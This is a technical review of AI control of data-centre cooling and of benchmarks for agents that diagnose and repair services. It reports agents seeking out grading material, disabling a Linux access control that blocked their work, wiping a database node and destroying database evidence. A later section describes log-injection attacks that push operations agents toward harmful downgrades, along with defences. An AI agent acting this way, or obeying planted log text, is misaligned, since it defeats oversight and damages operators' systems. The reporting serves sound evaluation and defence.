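In one of the two server rooms that Zhan and colleagues studied at a commercial data centre in China, the air-cooling units used 4.32% as much energy as the servers under PID control and 3.40% under RL. That is a 21% cut in the units' energy, but the saving is less than 1% of what the servers used. The RL controller also tended to open the cold-water valves slightly wider, which may have shifted some of the cooling load to the chillers, whose energy the comparison left out. The 21% figure compares a single day in November with a PID baseline from May. A better-matched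 test on four units ran RL for two weeks in June and PID for the next two, and RL was more efficient at every level of server load.

No breaches occurred in 2,000 hours, which is encouraging but limited evidence. If breaches happen at random and at a constant rate, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 2,000 hours, or about one every 28 days, at 95% confidence.

Zhan and colleagues also compared several controllers on a testbed with 22 servers, where overheating would matter less. Two of the other RL controllers used little energy but let the cold aisle get too hot, so energy savings are hard to judge without also knowing how often the controller breached the temperature limit.

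The alternating-day trial comes closest to E4 on Zhao and colleagues' scale, but only for energy use in ordinary buildings. No data-centre trial in the table has evidence as strong, even for energy use.

### Learning without overheating the servers

*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, finds that researchers rarely connect a model's prediction accuracy with the energy it saves. Luo and colleagues found one reason accuracy can mislead. The old control rules had kept many settings the same throughout the records, so a model could predict energy use well without using the settings at all, which would make it useless for choosing between them. To catch this, the team used each model to predict the effect of moving the chiller's setpoint by half a degree Fahrenheit, and compared the result with what engineers expected.

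Lazic and colleagues trained one model on a week of records from the PID loops and another on three hours of data recorded while the fans and valves moved at random within safe ranges. The controller that used the first model strayed further from its targets and cost more to run, even though that model had 56 times as much training data.

A controller therefore learns most from settings that operators would not normally choose, and trying them on live plant is risky. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) cites the risk of overheating and breaching service requirements as the reason for training offline, on past sensor data and simulated conditions the plant has not yet met. This protects the servers during training, but the controller's performance in those conditions then depends on how accurately the simulator models them.

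### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is a limit on actions. Lazic and colleagues build theirs into the formula for each new setting:

*u*[*t*+1] = max(*u*min, min(*u*max, *u*[*t*] + Δ·tanh(*z*)))

The optimiser may choose any value of *z*, but tanh(*z*) always lies between −1 and 1, so the setting cannot change by more than Δ in one step. The outer terms keep the setting within its range. Limits can also conflict. Luo and colleagues sometimes found that no setting satisfied everything the facility managers had asked for, so a controller needs a rule for what to do when no action is permitted.

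A second safeguard predicts future readings and leaves a margin for error. BCOOLER asks a group of neural networks for a prediction and discards an action unless

μ + α·σ ≤ *u*

where μ is the networks' average prediction, σ measures how much they disagree, α sets the caution and *u* is the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 °C, the average prediction is 24.4 °C, σ is 0.4 °C and α is 2. The sum is 25.2 °C, so the controller discards the action even though the average is below the limit. The networks all learn from the same records, however, so they can agree on a wrong answer, as reviewing agents can. Sensor faults can mislead them all in the same way.

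DCVerse corrects unsafe actions. If a controller proposes an action *a* outside the safe set, the system replaces it with the nearest safe one:

*a*_safe = argmin ‖*a*′ − *a*‖, over all *a*′ in the safe set

Replacing a controller's unsafe settings with the nearest safe ones works only if the safe set excludes dangerous combinations. Suppose an engineer allows supply air of 18 to 24 °C and fan speeds of 40% to 100%. If the controller outputs 26 °C and 30%, the settings become 24 °C and 40%. Both values are within their ranges, but warm air and slow fans together may not cool the servers under heavy load.

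Google's system first tests each action against a list of constraints set by its operators. The data centre's own control system then checks the instruction against a separate list before carrying it out, so a fault in the cloud software cannot by itself push the plant outside the local limits.

The last safeguard is to hand control back to the conventional controller. Google's operators can do this at any time by leaving AI mode. Luo and colleagues did it every day of their trials, but on a schedule rather than during a failure. In an emergency, the conventional controller has to start from whatever state the AI has left. Lazic and colleagues attribute part of their potential 9% saving to keeping temperature and pressure slightly higher, closer to their limits. If a hall runs warmer to save energy, the conventional controller has less time to act before it overheats. AI control does not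 always make a hall warmer, though. The controller that Zhan and colleagues tested made the cold aisle slightly cooler.

### Checks in a digital twin

A digital twin is a simulation that operators keep up to date with readings from the real plant. In the DCVerse design, several RL controllers each propose an action, and the twin simulates the result of each. The system corrects unsafe proposals, picks the best and can send it to an expert for approval before it reaches the equipment.

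The paper tested only part of this process. Its abstract describes case studies on a real cooling system, but the researchers trained, selected and scored the controllers in a digital twin of that system. In the twin, the best controller used 4.09% less energy than conventional rules and kept temperature and humidity within limits throughout. The twin's predictions of total cooling power were off by 1.86% on average, nearly half the saving, although some of that error would affect both controllers equally and cancel out. A controller could also learn to exploit a flaw in the twin, and a score from the same twin would not reveal it. A second model or a shadow-mode run on the real plant would be a better check.

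LC-Opt is also a simulation. It models the liquid cooling in the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. One group of agents controls the cooling towers and is rewarded for using less power. Another controls the coolant at the servers and is rewarded for keeping them cool. Naug and colleagues made the two groups independent because training them together worked poorly. They describe the thermal link between the two as weak, but the agents still act on one connected cooling system and could work against each other, like the performance and cost agents that add and remove the same servers. The coolant agents also divide a fixed flow between groups of servers, so opening one valve further leaves less coolant for the others. Simulation is a good way to find out how much such conflicts matter.

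The best evidence for staged deployment comes from trials on operating plant. Google took two years to move from AI recommendations to direct AI control. In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, the operator first let the AI run only 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room, then 6, then all of them. This works like a canary release, because the units still under PID control can make up for some of the AI's mistakes. Success with 4 units therefore does not establish that the AI can safely run all 11, because no PID-controlled units would remain to compensate.

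### How fast a liquid-cooled rack heats up

A fallback has to act before the servers overheat, and a simple heat balance gives a rough idea of the time available. If the cooling system stops removing heat, the time for the coolant to warm by Δ*T* is

*t* = *m*·*c*·Δ*T* / *P*

where *m* is the mass of the coolant, *c* its specific heat and *P* the power that goes into it. Suppose a rack puts 130 kW into 200 litres of water, which has a mass of about 200 kg and a specific heat of 4.19 kJ per kg per °C. A rise of 10 °C then takes

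200 × 4.19 × 10 / 130 ≈ 64 seconds

This assumes the water keeps circulating and mixes well, and it ignores the heat that pipes and metal absorb. If the pump stops, the water next to the processors heats up much faster. With 5 litres in contact with them, the same rise takes under two seconds.

A controller that acts every five minutes is far too slow for this. In 300 seconds, the 200 litres would warm by about 47 °C, although servers would normally slow down or switch off before then. Even a 30-second interval leaves little time. If the fault happens just after a reading and the fallback waits for two abnormal readings in a row, the second arrives after 60 seconds, which leaves about 4 seconds to act.

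The fallback in a liquid-cooled hall therefore has to be a fast local program that starts a spare pump, opens a valve or reduces the servers' power without waiting for a remote AI system or a person. Halving the power extends the 64 seconds to about 129, and adding a tank to bring the total to 2,000 litres extends the time to nearly 11 minutes. An agent could help diagnose the fault in that time, but the automatic response should already have started.

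### Power equipment and workload swings

None of the live trials above gave an AI system control of generators, switchgear or uninterruptible power supplies. The DCVerse paper describes deep RL in production data centres as still at an early stage, even for cooling, and leaves energy storage, renewable supply and workload management to future work.

The closest research is on software that decides where and when computing jobs run. The DCVerse paper cites one reinforcement learning scheduler that cut power use by more than 10% in a data centre with 1,152 processor cores, but groups it with early work done mostly in simplified simulations. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* describes controllers that choose job placement and airflow together, which is difficult because the two respond at different speeds.

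The difference in speed is even greater for power swings. Suppose an AI training job uses 10 MW, but drops to 6 MW for one second in every ten while all its processors pause to exchange results. Averaged over five minutes, the load is a steady 9.6 MW, so a controller that works from those averages cannot detect the swings. The cooling water smooths them out, but the electrical system has to follow each one immediately. An AI system could still help by planning ahead, for example by limiting how many jobs pause at once, and leave the second-by-second response to conventional electrical controls.

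A mistake with power is also harder to undo than a bad cooling setpoint. If an agent opens the wrong circuit breaker, any servers behind it with no other supply stop at once. Closing the breaker restores power, but the servers still have to restart, and any unsaved work is lost.

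## Benchmarks of agents that diagnose and repair services

Operators have let AI controllers run live cooling plant, but researchers mostly use practice systems to test agents that repair digital services. A benchmark is a shared set of test problems with a common scoring rule. The tester usually introduces the fault deliberately, so the right answer is known, and no customers are harmed if the agent makes the fault worse. Zhao and colleagues grade results of this kind E1.

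### Injecting a fault and checking the repair

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a test problem as *P* = (*E*, *I*, *F*, *O*), where *E* is the system, *I* the tools the agent may use, *F* the faults and *O* the checks on the agent's work. In one problem, the benchmark software installs a small social network on Kubernetes and sends it simulated traffic. It then sets the wrong network port for the user-account service, so requests to that service fail. The agent can query measurements, search logs, follow request traces and run Kubernetes commands, including commands that change the system. It submits a diagnosis in ordinary words, tries to repair the fault and reports when it has finished.

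A language model marks the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions about which component failed, what exactly is wrong with it and how far the damage extends. The pass mark is 7/9, so a diagnosis that gets one of these three topics entirely wrong fails. The model's marking matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. A program checks the repair by testing whether the fault has gone, users' requests succeed and the system is healthy.

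In a simpler kind of benchmark, the agent must identify the cause of a failure from recorded telemetry. Every agent sees the same evidence, so the comparison is fair and easy to repeat. But the agent cannot repair the service or try something to see how it responds. Clark and colleagues argue that using a recording reduces troubleshooting to sorting through logs.

Many testers create faults with tools that kill programs or drop network packets while the tool is running. This produces symptoms without a defect, and the only way to end them is to stop the tool. A wrong port number, by contrast, is a real defect that an agent can find and correct.

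### Finding the cause in stored data

OpenRCA, a 2025 benchmark built on recorded telemetry, contains 335 failures from three enterprise software systems. When it came out, the best model solved 11.34% of them. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) describes the strict scoring. The agent gets a 30-minute window of telemetry, about 2 GB, containing one or two faults. Depending on the case, it must identify one or more of the component, the type of fault and the start time to within 60 seconds. A case counts as solved only if every requested item is correct.

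Scores have risen since then, largely because researchers now give agents more knowledge of the systems in the benchmark. Gopal and Krishnan cite RCAFlow, which follows workflows built from troubleshooting documents. Using the model DeepSeek-V3, RCAFlow solved 34% to 47% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 10% to 16% without its knowledge base.

Their own experiment isolates this effect. They studied where a GPT-5.2 agent had gone wrong on one deployment of an online marketplace, extracted rules for telling the marketplace's faults apart, and tried the rules on a second deployment with the same structure. The agent solved 11 of the 78 cases there without the rules and 28 with them. It solved only 15 with rules that a model wrote from just the fault names and the list of measurements. An operator can therefore expect a general agent to improve after learning from the operator's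 own past failures, but the rules came from cases with known causes, and many real incidents are never reliably labelled with a cause.

A correct answer can also be a lucky one. An agent might blame the payment service because payment services often fail, without knowing how this failure reached the customer. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRCA 2.0*, built 500 new cases to detect this. Since they had injected the faults themselves, they could trace each one forward from the cause to the symptom and record every step. They tested eleven frontier language models, with these average results:

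| What the agent had to get right | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| At least one service where a fault began | 76.0% |
| Such a service, with a verified causal path to the symptom | 61.5% |
| The complete set of causes, with nothing missing or added | 20.7% |

Agents could not support their answer with a valid path in about a fifth of the cases where they named a correct service. The drop to 20.7% matters more for repair. If two faults are stopping payments and the agent finds only one, fixing that fault will not end the outage, and the engineer may doubt the diagnosis even though it was partly correct.

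Agents score much higher on other benchmarks, where the question is easier. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), the general research agent ThinkDepth.AI ranked the right component first in 90.0% of cases when running on Claude Sonnet and 79.2% when running on Qwen. Every agent designed for root-cause analysis did worse. OpenRCA's own agent scored 46.6%, partly because it gives the first answer it reaches. Gopal and Krishnan saw the same agent skip files and settle on the first anomaly it found.

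The newest models show the same gap between easy and hard questions. *RCA Bench* (2026), from Edge Delta, a company that sells monitoring software, contains 36 scenarios in which a model has to pick out the one code change that caused a fault. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both got full marks. The best models can now easily find a faulty release, at least when they choose from a short list that includes it. In Edge Delta's *Blast Radius Bench* (2026), the model has to reconstruct how a failure spread from service to service. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 0.726, and no model passed more than 65% of its trials.

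### Repairing a running service

AIOpsLab, ITBench and SREGym all give the agent a live system that it can change, but their scores are not comparable. AIOpsLab divides each failure into separate tasks for detection, localisation, diagnosis and repair, so its overall score mixes noticing a fault with fixing it. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports solving 66.3% of AIOpsLab's 86 tasks, up from a previous best of 41.9%. The 66.3% figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. An agent with a 20% chance of solving each task on a single attempt would score about 67%, since 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67. On a live service, failed attempts could do damage before one succeeded.

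Success rates are lower when averaged over single attempts. On 63 AIOpsLab tasks that Yang and colleagues kept out of training, their small model solved 42.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 41.3%.

On ITBench, STRATUS often needed only to restart programs. Clark and colleagues add that 6 of ITBench's 36 reliability scenarios rely on a tool that produces symptoms rather than defects. They carried 34 problems over from AIOpsLab and ITBench into SREGym. STRATUS, now running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, repaired 83.3% of them, so these older problems have become fairly easy for a good agent.

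SREGym has 90 problems, including disk faults, operating system faults, and failures with more than one cause. The researchers ran each agent on every problem three times without background noise and three times with it. The noise consisted of harmless disturbances, such as a program that crashes and restarts by itself.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, with noise | Both, on new kinds of failure |
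|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% | 28.2% |
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% | 17.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% | 15.4% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% | 10.3% |

The last column covers runs without noise on 13 problems of kinds that the older benchmarks lack. In one, a disk occasionally returns read errors. STRATUS and Claude Code diagnosed an application fault every time, and neither proposed testing the disk.

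Another new kind of failure is the metastable failure, which sustains itself after its trigger has gone. The researchers set a hotel-booking service to time out each request after 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times, then sent it 3,000 requests a second and briefly overloaded its processors. If every request fails, the retries alone come to 90,000 a second, so the service stays overloaded after the processors recover. This is an extreme version of the retry loop in the payment incident. The agents usually found the faulty retry settings or the shortage of capacity, but none recognised that the failure depended on both.

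Noise led every agent to mistake the first plausible anomaly for the fault. Some then found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it did not fit their initial diagnosis.

A wrong diagnosis did not always prevent a repair. STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 repaired 89% of the failures it had diagnosed correctly and 62% of those it had misdiagnosed. About 30% of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes the agent detected that the failure persisted and revised its diagnosis. At other times it matched a symptom to a standard remedy without identifying the cause. An operator who sees only that service has returned cannot tell which of these happened. In the second case, the incident report may record the wrong cause, which the team then wastes time fixing.

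STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 took under two minutes on average to submit a diagnosis but nearly 13 minutes to finish a repair, counting runs that timed out as 30 minutes. A service with a 99.99% availability target is allowed about 13 minutes of downtime in a whole quarter. Codex finished in just over six minutes on average but repaired fewer failures.

### What remains after the service comes back

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to measure any work left for the operator after a repair restores a service. Its 12 tasks include restoring power to a server by remote control, replacing failed storage, removing a dead database node and correcting a scheduler's settings. Depending on the task, the agent works on containers, virtual machines or physical servers. It usually has 30 minutes, and no person intervenes.

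The researchers tested 18 combinations of a model and the command-line program that runs it, and gave each combination three attempts at every task. A separate program scored each attempt between 0 and 1.

| Configuration | Mean score | Perfect attempts, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 with Claude Code | 89.2% | 28 (77.8%) |
| Grok 4.5 with Cursor CLI | 84.3% | 27 (75.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 83.1% | 26 (72.2%) |
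| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Claude Code | 52.6% | 13 (36.1%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenCode (lowest mean) | 45.5% | 13 (36.1%) |

Replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Fable 5 in Claude Code raised the mean score by more than 36 points. SREGym's published results for Sonnet 4.6 may therefore understate what Claude Code can do with a newer model.

Fable 5 completed eight tasks in every attempt, two tasks in two attempts out of three, and two tasks in none, so its 77.8% average is not its chance of completing any given task. Retrying would help with the tasks it completed only sometimes, but did not help with the two it never completed. Knowing which kinds of repair an agent cannot finish is more useful to an operator than knowing its average.

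Gao and colleagues also grouped the individual checks by what they test:

| Type of check | What it tests | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The service works and its data are consistent | 1,276 of 1,395 (91.5%) |
| Durability | The repair survives a restart or a fresh application of the settings | 131 of 162 (80.9%) |
| Cleanup | No incident markers, installation leftovers or outdated settings remain | 189 of 486 (38.9%) |

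A repair typically fails a durability check when the agent changes a setting in the running system but not in the file the system reads at startup. The service works until the next restart, which may come weeks later during routine maintenance, when nobody connects the outage with the earlier repair.

The three rates come from different tasks, so they do not show the same repairs failing at successive stages. The cleanup checks all belong to either the scheduler task, where agents passed 188 of 432 checks, or a task based on a real incident at a university computing centre.

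### The Pelican incident

Pelican is software that research institutions use to share data. In the original incident, the centre rebuilt a data server, which gave the server a new cryptographic identity. The central registry still held the old identity, so the system blocked requests for the data. To complete the task, an agent must correct the registry's record, get the connected caching and routing services working, and close the incident.

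Some agents saw that the registry listed the server as "approved" and did not compare the keys behind that status. Others corrected the keys but made another server unreachable, so the data still did not arrive. The better attempts restored the whole service and passed 14 of the 15 checks, but left in place the marker showing staff that an incident was open. Only one attempt in 54 removed it.

Passing 14 checks out of 15 earned only about half the marks, because of how Gao and colleagues weight them. If *p* is the share of attempts that passed a check, its weight is

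*w* = (1 − *p*) + 0.1

For the marker, *p* is 1/54, so the weight is about 1.08. Most of the other checks have low weights because nearly every attempt passed them, and together they count for about as much as the marker. This weighting is a sensible way to separate strong agents, but it depends on how often agents fail and not on how much harm a failure does. An agent can lose as many points for forgetting the marker as for leaving a service that does not work.

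The marker is still worth checking, because if it stays open, another engineer or agent might start repairing a healthy server. But a new employee might also forget to close it unless someone had explained the centre's routine. An operator can probably prevent many of these failures by putting the closing steps in the agent's instructions or having an ordinary program carry them out.

### A diagnosis that destroys the evidence

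The most serious lesson for agents with limited authority comes from a database task. SQLite, a widely used database program, can save changes in a separate file called a write-ahead log and copy them into the main file later, a step called a checkpoint. After a failure, the log may hold the only copy of the latest changes.

Suppose the main file contains 1,000 payments and a damaged log contains another 12. A careful engineer copies both files first. If an agent instead opens the database just to see what is in it, this can trigger an automatic checkpoint that discards the parts of the log that SQLite cannot read. The agent then sees 1,000 payments and can no longer recover the other 12.

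In 13 of the 18 configurations, at least one attempt destroyed evidence in this way. The other five recovered the database on every attempt, so the task was feasible. Each attempt in the benchmark began with a fresh copy, but if the agent had been working on the only copy, further attempts would not have helped.

An agent with L2 authority may only read, but it could still do this, because whether a command only reads depends on the program that runs it. A permission system that classes every database query as a read would allow this query. The proof behind STRATUS also assumes that investigation leaves the system unchanged. As a simple protection, ordinary software can copy the relevant files before the agent starts, and the agent can then investigate the copy.

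### Why 27 flagged commands are not a rate of harm

Gao and colleagues also audited the agents' commands, because an agent can reach a good result using dangerous commands. A language model checked suspicious commands against a list of seven kinds of dangerous action, such as deleting files, disrupting the network or bypassing safety controls. It flagged 27 of the 16,511 recorded commands, or 0.16%.

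Of those flags, 22 were for agents that looked for grading material, which affects how reliable the scores are more than how safe the infrastructure is. Three were for destructive actions, such as wiping a database node to make it rejoin its group after a network fault. The other two were for agents that switched off a Linux access control across a seven-machine deployment because one of its rules was blocking their work.

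The audit's figure of 0.16% is an unreliable estimate of the share of an agent's commands that are dangerous. The researchers had logs for 515 of the 648 scheduled attempts, and for one configuration they had a log of only one attempt in 36. The language model could miss or misjudge a command, and an unflagged command was not necessarily reviewed by anyone. The audit clearly missed some harm, since thirteen configurations destroyed evidence in the database task but only two have any flags for destructive file operations.

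Even a complete count of dangerous commands would be misleading if it were divided by the total number of commands. The average logged attempt contained about 32 commands, so an agent that ran 31 harmless queries and then deleted the payments database in every attempt would have a dangerous-command rate of about 3%. Counting the attempts that caused harm, and measuring how much, would be more informative, and an agent could not improve its score by running more queries.

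### From a benchmark to a live service

Injected faults are easier than natural ones in at least one respect, because someone has already thought of them. An operator who knows how to create a fault can often guard against it, so the outages that still happen tend to have causes that nobody tested. Many injected faults are also too simple. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that simple rules matched or outperformed the leading diagnostic models on four widely used benchmarks. They then injected 9,152 faults and kept the 1,430 that produced valid failures. On these harder cases, eleven existing methods ranked the right cause first only 21% of the time on average.

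The small number of tasks limits any conclusion about reliability. *Executable Ground Truth* (C and Yashwanth) tested six models on five incidents, and three of the models repaired all five. If those incidents were a random sample, a model with a true success rate of 55% would still have a 5% chance of repairing them all. On SREGym's 13 new problems, Claude Code's success rate rose from 28.2% to 48.7% when background noise was added. Noise is unlikely to have helped, so much of that difference is probably chance.

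Running the same InfraBench task three times measures how consistent the agent is on that task, not how it would do on others. The benchmark's 12 tasks are also not a random sample of any organisation's incidents. Seven involve distributed systems, only one involves hardware control, and none uses the kind of managed cloud service that many firms rent.

Agents in InfraBench also had root privileges, which allow almost any action on a machine, whereas a production agent should have much narrower permissions. Those limits would prevent some of the destructive shortcuts but might also block legitimate repairs, so neither the success rate nor the harm measured in InfraBench would carry over to production. Yang and colleagues provide some evidence that limits need not reduce performance. Their system, which uses one agent for read-only investigation and another that can make only listed changes,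 beat the previous best score on AIOpsLab. But the system also manages memory and long outputs differently, so the separation of permissions may not explain the gain.

The last difficulty is contamination, where a model has already been exposed to a test problem or its solution. Public benchmarks are especially vulnerable because their tasks and answers may end up in training data or appear in web searches. Gao and colleagues adapted the database task from an earlier public benchmark, so a perfect score on it is weaker evidence than one on an unseen problem.

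An operator can deal with some of these problems by building a private benchmark from its own past incidents, giving the agent the permissions it would have in production and continuing the checks after a restart. To test for destructive diagnosis, the operator could include records that exist in only one place and see whether they survive the investigation.

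## Tests with missing, false or planted telemetry

Benchmarks such as AIOpsLab and SREGym mostly give agents complete and accurate telemetry. During a real outage, some telemetry may be missing, late or wrong, and an attacker may have planted some of it. An agent that reasons well from false telemetry can still take down a healthy service.

### From a sensor to an agent

A sensor or program produces a reading, and a collector on or near the same machine picks it up at intervals. The collector may average the readings or keep only a sample before it sends them to a store that the agent can query. Each step adds delay. If the collector takes readings every 30 seconds, the network adds 20 seconds and the store takes another 40 to make new data searchable, the agent's newest reading may be 90 seconds old. An agent that checks its repair after one minute would then be judging the repair by readings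 taken before it.

Operators often keep only a small share of request traces because there are so many. If a fault affects 50 requests and the collector keeps 1% of traces at random, the chance that it keeps no trace of those requests is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. An agent that finds no traces of failed requests therefore cannot conclude that no requests failed.

Zhao and colleagues also list clock differences as one reason evidence can be misaligned. Suppose a database fails and the checkout program fails one second later, but the database's clock runs two seconds fast. The checkout failure then appears first in the records, and an agent that blames the earliest failure will wrongly blame checkout.

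A controller in the facility plant acts continuously on its sensor readings, so a stuck sensor can do harm without anyone making a new decision. If the setpoint for a hall is 24 °C and the sensor sticks at 23.5 °C, the PID loop keeps receiving an error of half a degree. Its integral term keeps growing, so the loop keeps reducing the cooling while the hall heats up. If the integral term closes the cold-water valve by 2% of its travel per minute for each degree of error, a half-open valve will be shut in 50 minutes. An AI controller that learns from the same sensor would record lower energy use with no rise in temperature, which is the result its training rewards.

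### Diagnosis with part of the telemetry removed

Zero processor use indicates an idle machine, but a missing reading may mean that the collector has crashed. Many diagnostic models need an input of fixed size, so their designers fill gaps with a constant such as zero. Qian, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARMOR* that this makes a service with a crashed collector look healthy and idle, and this false signal can outweigh real signs of failure in the service's logs.

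Their remedy is to tell the model which data arrived. For each stream *k* (metrics, logs or traces), let *o*ₖ be 1 if the stream arrived and 0 if it did not. The usual input is

*x̃*ₖ = *x*ₖ if *o*ₖ = 1, and 0 otherwise

so an input of zero is ambiguous unless the model also receives *o*ₖ. ARMOR receives both, and learns to give a missing stream less weight.

Qian and colleagues tested ARMOR on recorded failures from a simulated online shop and a bank's management system, deleting whole telemetry streams and leaving the rest unchanged. With complete telemetry, ARMOR scored 17% higher than a rival model, ART, at ranking the true cause near the top for the shop, but only 3% higher for the bank. Without metrics, ARMOR was over 60% more accurate on both systems, even though the researchers had retrained ART with missing streams and given it the best of three methods for filling the gaps. Testing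 only with complete telemetry would have shown little difference between the models on the bank's system.

The researchers chose which telemetry streams to delete, whereas in production the loss often has the same cause as the incident. A surge in traffic can overload a service and crash its collector, or lead staff to reduce tracing to save bandwidth. Telemetry is therefore most likely to be missing in some of the incidents that are hardest to diagnose.

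Language models also depend on particular kinds of data. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, gave six open models alerts from two test systems and withheld one kind of alert at a time. Without metrics, the score for locating the fault typically fell by 0.07 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. This loss is large compared with the best scores with all the alerts, which were 0.45 on the easier system and 0.23 on the harder one. Without logs, the score for naming the type of fault fell by up to 0.13.

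Removing traces often improved the results. The models had concentrated on which service called which and neglected other connections, such as which programs shared a machine. The best models now available are much stronger and may make better use of traces. An operator can easily repeat the test with its own agent and past incidents.

Extra telemetry can also mislead an agent, but the background noise in SREGym did less harm to repairs than to diagnoses. Clark and colleagues attribute this to agents checking their work and trying again. Agents lose that protection if the telemetry they use to check a repair is wrong.

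Sometimes the remaining evidence is not enough to tell two causes apart. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) tests whether a model reports this, using pairs of records that look identical to the model but come from different faults. It covers failures in AI agents' own workflows, not in data centres, but operators could run a similar test by deleting the reading that settled a past diagnosis and checking whether the agent still names a cause.

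### Text planted in logs

Services record some of what their users send, so a stranger with no access to a system can get text into its logs. An agent then reads this text alongside genuine records.

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) is the first security analysis of this risk for operations agents. The peer-reviewed version covers 180 trials on three simulated services, with two agent designs and the models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. An attack succeeded if the agent proposed the harmful "repair" that the attacker wanted, such as replacing a program with an older version that has a known security hole. About 90% of the attacks succeeded overall, and 82.2% succeeded against the most resistant combination of agent and model.

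In a separate test, text that openly tried to override the agent's instructions never worked, and agents often identified it as an attack. The successful text looked like ordinary diagnostic information, and it also got past three existing detectors of planted instructions. Human approval may not be enough protection either. Pasquini and colleagues noticed that agents often added true details to the false explanation, such as the system's software version. These details would make the explanation more convincing to an engineer.

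The simulated services had no real fault for the agents to find. Attacks might succeed less often during a genuine incident, or against newer models, since GPT-4.1 resisted them better than GPT-4o. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts would succeed is 64%.

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield. Before the agent goes into service, the operator works out which parts of the telemetry can contain text from outsiders. Software then replaces that text with a neutral label, such as "User 12", before the agent reads it. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell when one user caused many errors. When the researchers repeated the attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded, and the agents did their normal work about as well as before.

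The defence fails if the operator overlooks a field, if a log has no regular structure, or if the attacker uses another route, such as a compromised tool. The defence could also hide the cause of a fault from the agent. For example, if an unusual character in a customer's name crashes the payment program, the agent will see only the label, though an engineer can still read the original log.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tests similar attacks on language models that help security staff. On average, 26.6% of attacks succeeded with a simple prompt and 11.8% with the strongest defence. These figures are not comparable with the 90%, because the tasks and the measure of success differ. Some attacks succeeded far more often than average. With GPT-4o mini and a simple prompt, one kind of planted text distorted 96% of the model's incident summaries. Attacks on recommended repairs succeeded at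 most 39% of the time, but in each success the model advised doing nothing about a confirmed attack.

Operators can also limit what a misled agent can do. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), the model picks from a fixed list of actions and ordinary software checks each one's details, so planted text cannot make the model write a command of its own. *PocketAgents* (2026) describes a similar check on an agent's report before any action, but acknowledges that a planted log line could still lead the agent to a wrong conclusion. A fixed list does not help if the harmful action is on it. Attackers in the trials by Pasquini and colleagues had the most success with downgrading a program, which looks like an ordinary rollback.

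### When monitoring causes the outage

On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services failed or slowed down for more than four hours. OpenAI's post-mortem, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, attributes this to an ordinary telemetry service that the company had just installed across its Kubernetes clusters to improve monitoring.

The new service made every machine in a cluster send requests to the control plane, and the work needed to handle each request grew in proportion to the size of the cluster. The total load therefore grew with the square of the number of machines, so a cluster with 50 times as many machines as a test cluster would have 2,500 times the load. OpenAI's test cluster had shown no problem. Before the rollout, engineers had checked how much processor time and memory the telemetry service used, but not how much load it put on the control plane.

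Services rely on the control plane to look up one another's addresses, but each machine kept a temporary copy of recent addresses. These copies hid the fault at first, because services kept working while the rollout continued. The copies expired over the next 20 minutes, after which services could no longer find one another and their repeated lookups added to the overload.

Alerts went off at 3:13 p.m., and engineers had identified the cause by 3:16, just as customers began to have problems. They had to remove the telemetry service but needed the control plane to do it, and it was too overloaded to respond. They shrank clusters, blocked some requests to the control plane and gave it more capacity until they regained access. The last cluster recovered at 7:38 p.m.

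Even an agent that diagnosed the fault instantly would have saved only about three minutes. If its write access depended on the same control plane, it would have been locked out along with the engineers, and any queries it sent there would have added to the load. OpenAI responded with plans for emergency access to the control plane, more gradual rollouts that also monitor the control plane's health, and changes to let services run longer without the control plane.

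Monitoring can also fail in an outage it did not cause, for example when it shares a network, power supply or login system with the service. Operators then cannot see what the service is doing when they most need to.

### An outage or a failed collector

Suppose a payment service normally receives 850 requests a second, and the rate in an agent's data suddenly falls to zero. Either customers cannot reach the service, or a collector has failed and the monitoring software is filling the gap with zeros. Suppose also that nine out of ten such falls in the past came from failed collectors.

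The agent should check when the last genuine reading arrived, which is possible only if the software stores that time separately from the value. It then needs evidence that does not pass through the suspect collector, such as a test payment from outside the data centre. Suppose a test payment succeeds 98% of the time when the service is working, and 5% of the time during an outage because it may take a route that still works. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an outage after a successful test are

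(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.05 / 0.98) ≈ 0.006

which is a probability of about 0.6%. After a failed test, the odds are

(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.95 / 0.02) ≈ 5.3

or a probability of about 84%. If the test's result comes back through the failed collector, the agent receives nothing, and it must not count that as a failed test.

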